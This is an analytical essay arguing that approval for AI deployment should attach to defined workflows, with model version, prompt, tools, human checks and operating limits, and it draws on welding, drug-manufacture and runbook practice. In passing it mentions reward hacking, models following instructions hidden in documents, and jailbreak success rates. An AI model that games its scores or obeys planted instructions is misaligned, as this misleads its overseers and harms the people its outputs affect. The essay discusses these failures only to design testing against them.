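# Certifying workflows instead of models as the unit of AI deployment approval

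## Approving a model and approving a workflow

Organisations usually need permission from their own management, a customer or a regulator before they put artificial intelligence to work. What the permission covers determines what people test, what they may do afterwards and when they have to ask again. Much of the public debate on AI safety has focused on approving the model. A developer trains a new model, tests it, judges it safe enough and releases it, and customers then use it for purposes that nobody listed beforehand. Permission can also cover one defined job that uses a model, together with the software around the model, the people who check its output and the limits on what it may access or change.

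An AI model is a trained mathematical function that computes an output from an input, such as a paragraph of text or an X-ray image. Recital 97 of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, describes models as components that become AI systems only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. A workflow is a task pipeline with stated inputs, steps, AI and non-AI components, human checks, permissions and outputs.

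Suppose a benefits agency wants help with the medical letters that people attach to disability claims. A text-recognition program turns each scanned letter into text. A language model picks out the diagnoses and dates and drafts a one-page summary. A short script compares the dates with the claim form and flags any mismatch. A caseworker then reads the summary beside the original letter and decides the claim. The model can access one claim file at a time and write one draft, but it cannot send letters. All of this together is the workflow, and the agency could replace the model without changing any other part.

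Model approval permits the release of a trained model for general use, without naming each task. Workflow approval permits one workflow to run for one stated purpose within stated limits, and a certificate records the decision. The certificate has to state the intended use (the purpose, users, subjects and setting covered) and the operating limits (the range of inputs and conditions within which the approval holds). The benefits agency's certificate might cover typed English letters of up to ten pages and exclude handwriting.

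The boundary between a model and a system can matter in a legal dispute. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) recounts the case of Clearview AI, a US company that trained a facial recognition system on up to three billion images. Regulators said the system violated privacy rights. Clearview answered that its algorithm was a neutral model, separate from its database of encoded faces. The company kept operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Those outcomes differed mostly because privacy laws differ, but the case illustrates how much can depend on which component people judge.

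| | Model approval | Workflow approval |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies | The developer, most often to its own management | The organisation that will run the workflow |
| What the tests cover | Capabilities and safeguards across many tasks, with no particular use in view | The whole pipeline, human checks included, on cases like those it will receive |
| What approval permits | General release under the developer's terms of use | One purpose, within the operating limits |
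| What voids it | Seldom anything fixed in advance; a new model gets a new decision | A change of purpose, component or input beyond what the certificate allows |
| Who answers for failure | The developer for the model, and users for what they do with it | A named person or body that accepted the risk of running it |

The right-hand column describes a design assembled from existing practice, not an established scheme to which a company can apply today. Process certification, as in welding, contributes the idea that an approval covers a written procedure and lapses when certain features of the procedure change. Runbook automation, in which software carries out written procedures for operating and repairing computer systems, contributes ways of limiting each step. Medical-device law contributes approval for one intended use; the US Food and Drug Administration authorises devices, not the general-purpose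 models inside them. Two sets of rules written for AI come closer to the full design, but both omit parts of it.

### Release decisions and general-purpose models

Developers mostly approve their own models. After government summits on AI safety in the UK and South Korea, 16 large developers agreed to publish their safety frameworks, the documents in which a company says which dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes two early frameworks. Google DeepMind set "critical capability levels", thresholds at which a model may pose heightened risk unless the company adds protection, for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. OpenAI tested before release whether its models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and how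 persuasive and autonomous they were. Both companies have since revised their lists. In each case, the developer runs benchmarks, has experts attack the model to find its weak points (red teaming), adds safeguards where the results show a need for them, and decides whether to approve the model.

Some of those safeguards are outside the model. A report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, treats model-level and system-level mitigations together, and its examples include classifiers and monitoring end users. A release decision can therefore depend on protections that work only while customers use the model through the developer's own service. That monitoring doesn't cover anyone who runs a copy of the trained model on their own machines. Approval of a model may therefore depend on how the model is used, though this condition is often unwritten.

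The AI Act turns part of this practice into law. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into a variety of downstream systems. The definition excludes models still in research or prototyping. Providers must keep technical documentation, give the companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and secure the models against attack.

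None of these duties depends on a named task. A provider notifies the European Commission that its model has crossed the threshold, but does not need a licence before selling it, so this tier is approval only in a loose sense.

### Rules that attach to a use

The same Act has another tier for high-risk AI systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended use. Annex III lists uses such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The provider of a system for one of these uses must state its intended purpose, manage the risks, test the system against that purpose, build in logging and human oversight, and write instructions for the organisations that will use it. Before sale, the system must undergo a conformity assessment, which the provider carries out itself for most Annex III uses. A substantial modification requires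 a new assessment.

Most of this does not yet apply, so nobody has years of experience with the high-risk tier. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came out on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later. It moved the start of the high-risk duties for stand-alone Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported. AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and machinery, has until 2 August 2028. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* gives a date of 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. The Commission was still drafting its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

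A product can fall under both tiers at once, so the Act's drafters evidently did not think they had to pick one unit. In its answers to common questions about the Act, the European Commission gives the example of AI agents, programs in which a model plans and carries out steps towards a goal. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model, and it counts as an AI system because it has some form of interface, so the rules for models and the rules for systems both apply.

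Even in the high-risk tier, the assessment covers a system that a provider may sell to many customers, not a workflow. It can examine the screen on which a caseworker sees the summary of a medical letter. It may not show whether the caseworkers in a particular office have time to read the letter as well, which the Act leaves mostly to duties on the organisation that uses the system.

The rules for US federal agencies apply to a unit closer to a workflow. The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) applies its strictest requirements to "high-impact" uses. A use is high-impact when the AI's output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memo presumes that 15 categories of use are high-impact, from the movements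 of robots that could injure people to decisions on eligibility for benefits. The same language model could therefore fall under these requirements when an agency uses it to decide who is eligible for benefits, but not when an office uses it to draft a staff newsletter.

For each high-impact use, an agency must follow seven minimum practices: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, operator training, human oversight, a route to human review and appeal, and a channel for feedback from users and the public. The impact assessment comes close to being a certificate. It states the intended purpose and expected benefit, how well the data and the model suit that purpose, the likely effects on privacy and civil rights, and the schedule for reassessment. It also includes comments from a reviewer inside the agency who took no part in the development, and the signature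 of the person who accepts the risk. An agency without access to the model's internals may test it by sending queries and observing the outputs, as most buyers of commercial models would have to.

M-25-21 also calls for reassessment after a "significant modification", which is an update to the application, or to the conditions in which people use it, that alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. If a high-impact use does not meet the minimum practices, the agency must safely stop using the AI function. Small, time-limited pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The officer may also waive a practice in writing where following it would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The memo does not cover national security systems. Its requirements apply only to the functions that rely on AI and not to the whole information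 system around them, so an agency could comply without ever testing its pipeline from end to end.

These rules have outlasted a change of administration. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) compares M-25-21 with the Biden administration's March 2024 memo, which it replaced, and finds that much of the structure survived, including the requirement to comply or stop. Friedler worked on the earlier memo and so is not a disinterested party, but the two texts support the finding. M-25-21 was still in force in late August 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, issued guidance on how it applies to hiring.

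That guidance has a weak point. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports OPM's view that several common uses, including support for evaluating applicants, are generally not high-impact. OPM reasons that when an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result, the official has supplied the justification, so the AI's output is no longer the principal basis for the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that summaries and recommendations about a candidate will clearly affect who gets the job, and that this reading exempts the tool from the minimum practices. The objection looks right from the standpoint of workflow approval, which tests the human check as one of the workflow's components. OPM instead treats the check as a reason to skip the testing,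 so nobody measures how independent the official's review is.

### Whether safety belongs to the model

These rules reflect a dispute about whether a model can be safe or unsafe apart from its use. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (Normal Tech, March 2024) that, with few exceptions, it cannot. Their first example is phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords or install malicious software. A phishing email may say that a deadline is near and ask the recipient to open an attachment. The text reads like ordinary office mail, and the harm is in the attachment, which the model that wrote the email never receives. To ensure that a model never wrote a phishing email, a developer would have to make it refuse to write any emails.

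Whether an output does harm often depends on facts outside the request. A person with bad intentions controls which of those facts reach the model and can leave out the revealing ones. The developer must then either refuse a whole class of harmless requests or let the harmful ones through. Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in biology, where most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist would ask concern ordinary laboratory work. They also find it in disinformation, noting that true but misleading social media posts did about 50 times as much as false ones to increase vaccine hesitancy. A model that produced only true statements could still summarise the news for someone who added a misleading frame afterwards.

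Their biological example also relies on a judgement that, with the models of early 2024, information was not the bottleneck for an attacker. That judgement can go out of date, but the argument from missing context does not depend on it.

This argument supports workflow approval less than it first appears to. The essay is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor think its argument applies less strongly to accidents, bias and adversarial inputs. The people in their examples would never apply for a certificate. They recommend defenses where the harm would occur, in email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, and monitoring by whoever hosts the model. The argument does show that a good result on a model-level test cannot certify any particular use as safe. For an honest applicant, a workflow can fill that gap because it fixes the purpose, the users and the data before the first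 request arrives.

Safeguards can also get some of the missing context directly. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) addresses the same problem, that one request may be harmless or harmful depending on who sends it, and proposes verifying users through institutional affiliation or the identity checks that banks use. Existing safeguards tend to infer the context from the request itself, where an adversary can easily fake it, while a verified identity is harder to fabricate. If such checks work, the lack of context partly results from how developers have built their services so far, rather than from a fixed limit on what safeguards around a model can do.

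Cullen O'Keefe replied within two months in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), accepting a number of the essay's points but rejecting its title. Some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at that of the system or setting, and a blanket statement that excludes either does not help in choosing between them.

The essay partly supports O'Keefe. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that some content, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, is harmful however it is used, and that models should refuse to make it. They first put non-consensual intimate images in the same class, but reclassified them as an instance of their rule after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person pictured consented. They still called a blanket refusal to generate nudity a worthwhile trade, because the lost uses matter far less than those lost by refusing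 to write emails. This is very nearly O'Keefe's position, since it uses a trade-off to justify a model-level safety measure even though the model lacks the context.

Another reason to keep some checks on the model is that, although safety can depend on context, a single defect can make many contexts less safe. A model that tends to obey instructions hidden in the documents it processes would be a hazard in the benefits agency, where strangers send in the letters, and in every other workflow that handles outsiders' text. One test of the model would find the defect with less effort than a hundred separate workflow tests, some of which would miss it. *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) adds that advanced AI may do harm during development, before anyone has a workflow to submit. O'Keefe's reply therefore establishes that model checks have a place, but not which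 risks they should cover.

McDermid, Jia and Habli, safety engineers at the University of York, call the assessment of a system in its context of use "downstream" safety. They call the assessment of a general-purpose model's capabilities and safeguards, apart from any particular application, "upstream" safety. They use a humanoid robot to show why context matters. In a care home, the robot works close to frail people who move unpredictably, so the engineers limit the force it can apply and take great care over the control software. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

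Downstream engineers often record their reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. A car industry standard also allows engineers to analyse a component before its use is settled. McDermid and colleagues are wary of this. One of them advised on a flat electric motor that a designer could fit at every wheel, on the rear axle and at each front wheel, or only at the rear. Covering every arrangement was more complex than analysing one actual design. This is one hardware example, but a language model has far more possible arrangements than a motor.

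McDermid and colleagues make the same point by comparing failure rates. Safety engineers may aim for at most one unsafe failure in a million operations, while attempts to break through language models' safeguards have succeeded at rates in the tens of percent. McDermid and colleagues don't treat this gap as damning, because the acceptable rate depends on what a failure does, which upstream tests largely leave out. A broken safeguard has different consequences in a program that drafts internal summaries than in one that sets the dose on a syringe pump.

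According to the paper, upstream testing can still help downstream by revealing general ways in which models go wrong, such as reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task the score was meant to measure. Engineers could then ask what each of these failures would look like in a given application. They could also look for shared weaknesses, since two safeguards built on the same underlying model may fail together. An overall safety case would combine separate arguments about the general-purpose model, the model as adapted to a purpose, the wider system and the ethics of using it. The paper is conceptual, does not test the method, and describes its account of these general failure classes as speculative. Downstream analysis also requires access to the design, which the buyer of a commercial model rarely has.

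The proposal also applies to regulators. A maritime agency would judge the use of AI to plan a ship's voyage, because it knows ships, but it lacks the legal powers and staff to examine risks beyond its field. A national AI regulator would give it knowledge about the models and watch for failures that no single agency could see, such as the booking systems for every form of transport going wrong in the same way at the same time.

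## Defining the approved procedure, as in welding and drug manufacture

A certificate for a workflow is only as good as its description of the workflow. Welders and drug manufacturers have long written such descriptions because they cannot find every bad product by inspection. An engineer has to pull a weld apart to measure how much force it can withstand, and a drug company has to dissolve a tablet to measure its strength, so neither can run these tests on the products they intend to use or sell.

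ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management, requires organisations to validate a process if they cannot verify its product by measuring it afterwards. Validation means showing that the process can achieve the planned results, and it must be repeated periodically. The FDA's *Process Validation* (2011), guidance for drug manufacturers, starts from the same principle. Manufacturers have to build quality into the process because inspecting and testing the product cannot adequately assure quality.

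Office work with AI has a milder version of the problem. A caseworker can check a model's summary of a medical letter by reading the letter, but doing so every time uses up much of the time the model saved. A wrong summary can also read as smoothly as a right one. The agency therefore needs evidence that the procedure works before it relies on any single output.

### The test weld and the test of the welder

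TWI's *Welding procedure*, a guide from a British welding research organisation, describes the usual European route to approval. The manufacturer drafts a preliminary specification that fixes the welding variables. A competent welder at the company follows the draft to make a test weld, and the manufacturer records how the welder made it and the results of testing it. If an examiner approves the record, the manufacturer uses it to write one or more final specifications, and the welder's work instructions come from those.

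The specification gives the ranges within which a welder may work. According to Inspectioneering's *Welding Procedures & Qualifications*, the record contains the values actually used on the test piece, the test results and the manufacturer's certification that the record is accurate. An inspector can ask for both and compare them.

If someone changes certain features of the procedure, called essential variables, beyond a stated range, the approval lapses until the manufacturer tests the procedure again. TWI gives material type, welding process, thickness range and sometimes welding position as examples. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) has much longer lists in its boiler and pressure vessel code, which divides the variables for each welding process into essential, supplementary essential and nonessential (ASME, 2019).

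In manual arc welding with a coated metal rod, lowering the preheating temperature by more than 55°C or switching to a filler metal from a different group changes an essential variable and requires a new test. The shape of the groove between the two pieces is a nonessential variable, so the manufacturer can change it by amending the written procedure. Supplementary essential variables matter only where the weld has to meet a toughness requirement. If one of them changes, such as when heat input increases, the manufacturer welds an extra test piece to check toughness and keeps the rest of its evidence.

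ASME also requires a manufacturer to test a joint between two metals from different groups, even if it has already qualified a procedure for welding each metal to itself.

The welder takes a separate test. TWI's *The differences between welder and weld procedure approval* explains that the procedure test shows that a weld made by the procedure has the required strength, ductility and toughness. The welder's test shows that the welder can make a weld free of defects, and it involves less destructive testing. A feature can matter in only one of the tests. For manual arc welding, ASME treats a new welding position as nonessential for the procedure but essential for the welder.

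A welder who passes may also make joints that welding engineers consider easier than the test joint. Under the European standard, the employer or an examiner confirms the certificate every six months, and the welder has three ways to renew it. The welder can retake the test every three years or have two recent welds tested every two years. The certificate can also stay valid with no end date if the welder stays with the same manufacturer, the manufacturer's quality programme has passed verification, and the manufacturer documents that the welds are still acceptable.

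### Three stages of drug process validation

FDA guidance defines process validation as collecting and evaluating data, from process design through commercial production, to establish scientific evidence that a process can consistently deliver a quality product. The details of the guidance are not binding, but US law requires validation. A drug counts as adulterated if its maker does not follow good manufacturing practice, even if nobody has found a fault in it.

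In the first stage, process design, engineers work out what makes the product vary. Differences in ingredient lots, operators and room conditions may all contribute. They change several inputs together in planned experiments, because the changes can interact, and use the results to set acceptable ranges. Some properties are hard to measure in the product, such as whether a purification step has removed viruses, so the FDA wants particular attention to operating limits and monitoring during production.

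In the second stage, process qualification, staff first check that the equipment works across its expected operating ranges, under a realistic load and through the stoppages and restarts of normal production. The manufacturer then runs the whole process with the actual plant, trained staff, ingredients and written procedures. It must set out the tests, sampling plan and acceptance criteria in advance. Laboratory data can support the result, but the decision to start selling the drug should rest on batches made at commercial scale.

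The third stage, continued process verification, lasts as long as production. The manufacturer collects and analyses data to check whether the process stays under control as materials, equipment, staff and surroundings change. Sampling starts at a heightened level and falls to a routine one as evidence builds up.

To manage change, welding relies heavily on a fixed list of variables, while the FDA prefers to treat a variable's importance as a matter of degree, which the manufacturer reassesses as it learns more. An AI workflow probably needs both approaches. A list works for deliberate changes, such as editing a prompt, while continued verification can detect changes that nobody in the company decided on.

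### A certificate for paying invoices

A hypothetical company receives supplier invoices by email. A language model reads each invoice and extracts the supplier, order number, items, prices and total. An ordinary program compares these with the company's purchase orders and delivery records. If everything agrees and the total is no more than $5,000, the program pays the invoice without review. A clerk decides all other cases. The company's certificate might contain the following entries.

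| Part of the certificate | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Paying existing suppliers for goods that the company ordered and received |
| Input classes | Typed invoices in English and US dollars, sent as PDF files from suppliers' registered email addresses, with separate classes for digital originals and scans; no handwriting or credit notes |
| Model version | One dated version from a named supplier, with its settings |
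| Prompt | Version 12 of the instructions, with a digital fingerprint that reveals any edit |
| Tools | Read orders, deliveries and the supplier list; submit a payment; no access to change bank details |
| Rule checks | Supplier, order number, quantities and prices match; no earlier payment for the same invoice; the bank account is the one on file |
| Human checks | A clerk decides every mismatch and every invoice above $5,000 with the original open; a second clerk reviews a random sample of automatic payments each month |
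| Operating limits | Up to ten pages an invoice; up to $5,000 an invoice and $50,000 a day without review |
| Essential variables | Any change to the model, prompt, tools, rule checks, input classes or payment limits; more than 60 reviews a day for one clerk |
| Owner | The head of accounts payable, who accepted the risk |

Version pinning fixes the workflow to one identified model version, so that the supplier's updates do not reach it automatically. Software also needs to enforce the limits while the workflow runs, because writing them down does not stop the workflow from exceeding them.

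The rule checks will catch many of the model's mistakes, since a misread total is unlikely to match the order, but they won't catch all of them. Suppose a supplier delivers the same goods at the same price every month, and an invoice mentions both the March and April orders. If the model picks the wrong one, every check still passes and the payment looks normal. The company may only discover the mistake when it refuses the supplier's next invoice as a duplicate. This is a reason to test the procedure with difficult cases before approving it, since inspecting the payments would probably miss such an error.

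The certificate allows no edits to the prompt, whereas a welder is allowed 55°C of variation. Welding engineers know from metallurgy and a long record of tests which changes matter, but nobody has a comparable table for prompts. ASME also groups metals so that a test on one can cover others in its group, and nobody has grouped language models that can safely replace each other. The company should therefore start with a strict list and relax it when its own experiments show that a type of change is harmless. Using a method from drug process design, it could vary invoice layouts, scan quality and prompt wording together and measure the errors.

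Supplementary essential variables could also be useful here. If the company began accepting invoices through a public web form, the model would read them as accurately as before, but strangers could submit files with hidden instructions. The company could keep its accuracy results and add a test against such attacks.

### Whether the model resembles the material or the welder

Welding codes have one list of essential variables for the procedure and another for the welder, so a company that borrows the method has to decide which list the model belongs on. If it treats the model as part of the procedure, like the metal, then after each new version the company must retest the invoice workflow before its certificate is valid again. If it treats the model like the welder, the procedure stays approved when one qualified model replaces another. The company could then keep a list of models that have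 passed a standard invoice-reading test and switch between them freely.

Comparing a language model to a worker has some appeal, because the model can give different answers to the same question. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, points out that drug factories have always relied on people whose work varies, and manage them by defining their duties, testing their competence and monitoring their work. But Drapeau, a consultant to drug manufacturers, proposes that each qualification cover a particular person using a particular version of a system for a particular task. A change to any of these, including replacing the model, requires a reassessment.

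Drapeau's model for such a test is the aseptic process simulation, in which staff rehearse filling sterile drug containers, using a growth medium in place of the drug. The staff, room and equipment pass or fail together. Drapeau has seen a simulation fail because of an operator's technique, though the equipment was fine. The article is an opinion piece by someone who sells this kind of advice, and it has no data on AI workflows, but the analogy does show how an industry can test people and equipment as one unit.

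Two features of the welder's approval do not carry over to a model. Welding engineers broadly agree on which joints are easier than the test joint, whereas a model that handles a crowded ten-page invoice may fail on a short one that any clerk would find easy. The welder's test can also be fairly light because the procedure test has already established the strength of the weld. The invoice workflow has no accuracy independent of its model, because every later check uses the data the model extracts. As in the rule about joining two metals, good results for one model with one prompt, and for another model with another prompt, do not cover a new pairing.

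The company should therefore treat the model as a material when deciding what a replacement voids. How much it must retest afterward is a separate question. The company should still check the model periodically, as in welder approval, because a hosted model may not stay as constant as a metal. Drapeau notes that the supplier can alter the model's weights, built-in instructions, safety filters or supporting infrastructure, and the customer may be unable to see the change.

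The clerk is the closest match to a welder. The company can periodically test each clerk on invoices with planted errors, under normal time pressure. Drapeau recommends tests like this, such as whether a reviewer notices a materially altered fact, over general AI-awareness training. TWI says that when a contract or standard requires approval for automatic welding, the people who set up the equipment need it, but those who only load and unload the equipment do not. By the same reasoning, the invoice company would need to qualify whoever edits the prompt but not the assistant who forwards the emails.

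### Readiness contracts for company-built agents

Many companies now have workflows that nobody approved in this way. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) describes an agent in the legal department of a large aerospace company, built by staff who were experts in their field but not engineers. When the agent began to handle sensitive work, someone asked how anybody would notice if it stopped working correctly and who would get the alert, and no one could answer.

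Levy and Berger propose a "readiness contract", a list of the minimum observable conditions under which an agent counts as fit to operate. Their example is an agent that extracts information from technical documents, and it has five conditions:

- The source documents and the search index are reachable.
- Representative queries return current and relevant material.
- The tools run and return the expected fields.
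- The output has the required structure and mandatory fields.
- The agent has a valid owner and a route for escalating problems.

Software checks the conditions on a schedule and after relevant changes. A failure in a minor agent may only produce a message to its owner, while a failure in an agent that supports regular operations can restrict its use until someone fixes it.

A readiness contract gives much weaker assurance than a certificate. The invoice workflow could meet all five conditions and still misread one total in twenty, because a few representative queries might miss the errors. Levy and Berger accept that the contract does not prove an agent's answers correct. But a workflow that passed a thorough test in May may lose access to the delivery records in June because a password expired, and the certificate would not reveal it. The contract is best understood as a low-effort part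 of continued verification, and the company could add one to its certificate.

The evidence for the method is thin so far. Levy and Berger built an auditor from a customised version of ChatGPT and tested it on six scenarios, including a missing source document, a tool error and an agent with no owner. Its decisions matched the expected findings in all six, but Levy and Berger wrote both the scenarios and the expected findings, and did not measure missed faults or false alarms. The auditor also depends on a language model, so it can fail in the same ways as the agents it audits.

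The auditor's handling of missing evidence is worth copying. In two scenarios it lacked the evidence to decide, so it reported the condition as unknown or impossible to verify from outside rather than as a pass. The invoice company is in a similar position with its pinned model, because it can record the version name that the supplier reports but may have no way to confirm what the supplier is running.

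### Certifying the organisation, and the paperwork objection

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which consists of the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation manages its use of AI. An auditor can certify a company against it. A supplier could learn something from the certificate about how the company deals with mistakes, but not how often the invoice workflow makes them. In principle the company could pay one invoice in fifty incorrectly and stay certified, if it recorded the errors and followed its own procedure for handling them.

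The two kinds of certificate can support each other. For example, a manufacturer with a verified quality programme can renew a welder's certificate without the periodic retest, but it must still document acceptable welds from that welder.

Certification of performance is likely to take longer to develop. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), by the UK government body CDEI, draws on interviews with experts in fields such as aerospace, nuclear safety and medical devices. It found that certification was consistently among the last governance tools to mature, because it depends on agreed standards and ways of testing against them. Forster, Schilling and colleagues found in *AI Assessment in Practice* that regulations and technical standards for AI did not make clear which methods and measurements an assessor should use, so they collected 95 technical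 methods for their own certification scheme.

That scheme separates three kinds of evidence: the processes an applicant follows, the documents it keeps and the technical tests it runs. The separation is useful because the three are easy to confuse. For the objective on performance metrics, for example, the applicant has to choose suitable metrics, justify the choice and state the performance it expects, all of which it can do in writing before measuring anything. Forster and colleagues require technical tests elsewhere in the scheme, but a company that reported only how many requirements it had met would not show which of them involved testing.

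The usual objection to process certificates is that they reward paperwork, and it partly applies to welding. The manufacturer chooses which of its welders makes the test weld. Under one alternative route, it can skip a new test weld by documenting that it has satisfactorily made the same type of joint before. AI has also made paperwork much easier to produce. Drapeau describes an April 2026 FDA warning letter to a manufacturer that had used AI-generated specifications and master production records without adequate review by its quality unit. If approval had depended on having the right documents, generating them would have helped this company get approved.

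Both industries deal with this by making approval depend on a test result, which documents cannot supply. A test weld, for example, must reach the required strength. The invoice company can do the same by running the whole workflow on real invoices for which it already knows the correct decisions, with some planted duplicates and false totals. Someone who did not write the prompt should choose the cases, and their number should depend on the error rate the company needs to rule out. The company still needs a record of the model version and prompt to know what the result applies to.

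### Europe's draft rules for AI in drug manufacturing

*Annex 22*, a draft addition to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), applies many of these ideas to AI. PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, prepared it with the European Medicines Agency (EMA). The draft covers critical uses of AI, which are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

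Under the draft, a manufacturer must describe the model's intended use and inputs in detail, including rare variations, and divide the inputs into subgroups where relevant. The manufacturer must also set acceptance criteria before testing, and the model must do at least as well as the process it replaces. Change control covers the model, the system around it and the whole process in which people use it. After a change to any of these, the manufacturer must consider whether to test the model again and justify a decision not to. These requirements are close to a workflow certificate, although most of the testing requirements concern the model.

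The draft, however, applies only to models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. Generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". For non-critical work, qualified staff must be responsible for checking that the output is suitable.

This position may change. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* reports that the consultation ran from July to October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments. Many respondents preferred risk-based rules to a ban on particular technologies, according to GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations*. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* describes a workshop in summer 2026 on whether guardrails could make generative models acceptable. The agency asked experts how guardrails could stay effective when the underlying model changes, and whether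 some critical decisions should remain off limits regardless of safeguards.

The annex was still a draft in early November 2026. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) targets the last quarter of 2026 for sending a final text to the European Commission, and EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, put publication in early 2027.

The requirement for identical outputs makes results easier to reproduce, but it is hard to defend as a test of quality because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Drapeau observes that drug companies already validate biological assays whose results vary, by measuring the variation and setting limits on it. Drapeau sees greater problems in other parts of the draft, including the rule that test data must not have been used in training. A company that buys a language model cannot inspect its training data, so Drapeau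 considers it impossible to prove that the rule has been met.

That goes a little too far. The draft suggests collecting the test data after training has finished, and the invoice company could do this by testing a pinned model only on invoices that arrived after its release. Some would still resemble older invoices, but so will those the workflow has to handle. The company may find it harder to show that the workflow does at least as well as the process it replaces, because it would first have to measure how often its clerks make mistakes. Drapeau says most organisations have never measured this.

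The draft also lets a manufacturer test a model less thoroughly when a person makes the final decision, but only if the manufacturer monitors that person's training and consistency as it would for any manual process. In Pharmaceutical Online, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a case that shows why a reviewer may not be enough. A drug company used an AI tool to classify the risk of manufacturing deviations, and its quality team approved each classification. At one site, every deviation came out as low or medium risk. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging, so its reports lacked words such as "sterile" and the tool scored the deviations too low.

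Each classification had looked plausible to the people who approved it, and the pattern became visible only when someone compared several months of results by site. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it was not trained on, which in effect makes the site an essential variable. The invoice company would be wise to do the same for its subsidiaries, whose suppliers may use different forms.

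## Limiting what a workflow may do when it runs, as in runbook automation

Software must enforce the limits in a certificate. Operators of large computer systems have dealt with this problem for decades, because even a routine repair can take a service down. They write the repair steps in a runbook and, over time, let software carry out more of them.

### From written instructions to a procedure that starts itself

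Google illustrates the change with a database whose main copy fails, so another copy has to take over. At first, an engineer makes the switch by hand. The engineer then writes a script and runs it when needed. Other teams start sharing a general version, and later the database comes with its own script. Finally, the database detects the failure and makes the switch automatically.

Google's advertising databases reached the final stage in 2009. Engineers wanted to run them on shared machines, where a database might have to move once or twice a week. A manual switch took 30 to 90 minutes, but the product needed it to take less than 30 seconds. The automated switch met that target 95% of the time.

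Automation also removes chances to notice that something is wrong. An engineer following written instructions can stop when the screen doesn't match them, but one who runs a script decides only whether to start it, and no one makes even that decision when a procedure starts itself. The software or whoever approved it then has to supply the judgement that the engineer used to. Google adds that operators who rarely do the work by hand lose their skills, so they may be unable to take over when the automation fails.

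The software can also go out of date. Google once had a central team run the scripts for setting up new computer clusters, instead of the teams whose services the scripts installed. Those services and their surroundings changed more than a thousand times a day, and the central team didn't know them well enough to keep up. Google eventually gave the job back to the service teams. This is a good reason for the head of accounts payable, rather than a central AI department, to own the invoice certificate.

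### Permission for a repeatable change

In ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services, work of this kind is called a "standard change", meaning a low-risk, well-understood and fully documented change that the organisation authorises in advance. Installing an approved program on an employee's laptop is a typical example. Staff assess the risk when they write the procedure and again if they alter it, but they don't need fresh approval each time they make the change. Other changes need individual approval, with a faster route for emergencies.

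Google similarly argues that when engineers can define a procedure well for one application, there is no point in having a person press a button every so often to let the system continue. A manager who had to approve every $40 invoice would probably soon stop reading them. The invoice certificate therefore works like a standard change, with one decision covering thousands of payments.

A procedure's inputs vary from run to run. Removing three servers may be routine, while removing three hundred with the same command causes an outage. An advance approval therefore has to limit the procedure's inputs and effects as well as list its steps.

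### Seven limits on a run

| Limit | What it does | In the invoice workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | Block the action unless certain facts hold | The order and delivery records are available, and the payment history contains no earlier payment |
| Narrow credentials | Give access only to what the procedure needs | An account that can pay suppliers on file but cannot add one or change bank details |
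| Dry run | Shows the effects without causing them | A list of the day's planned payments and their total |
| Cap | Sets the most that a run can alter | $5,000 an invoice and $50,000 a day |
| Stop condition | Halts the run at a sign of trouble | Mismatches reach twice their usual share, or a supplier reports a wrong payment |
| Rollback | Undoes the changes | Payments wait until evening, so that staff can still cancel them |
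| Log | Records each step as it happens | The invoice file, model version, extracted fields, check results and payment reference |

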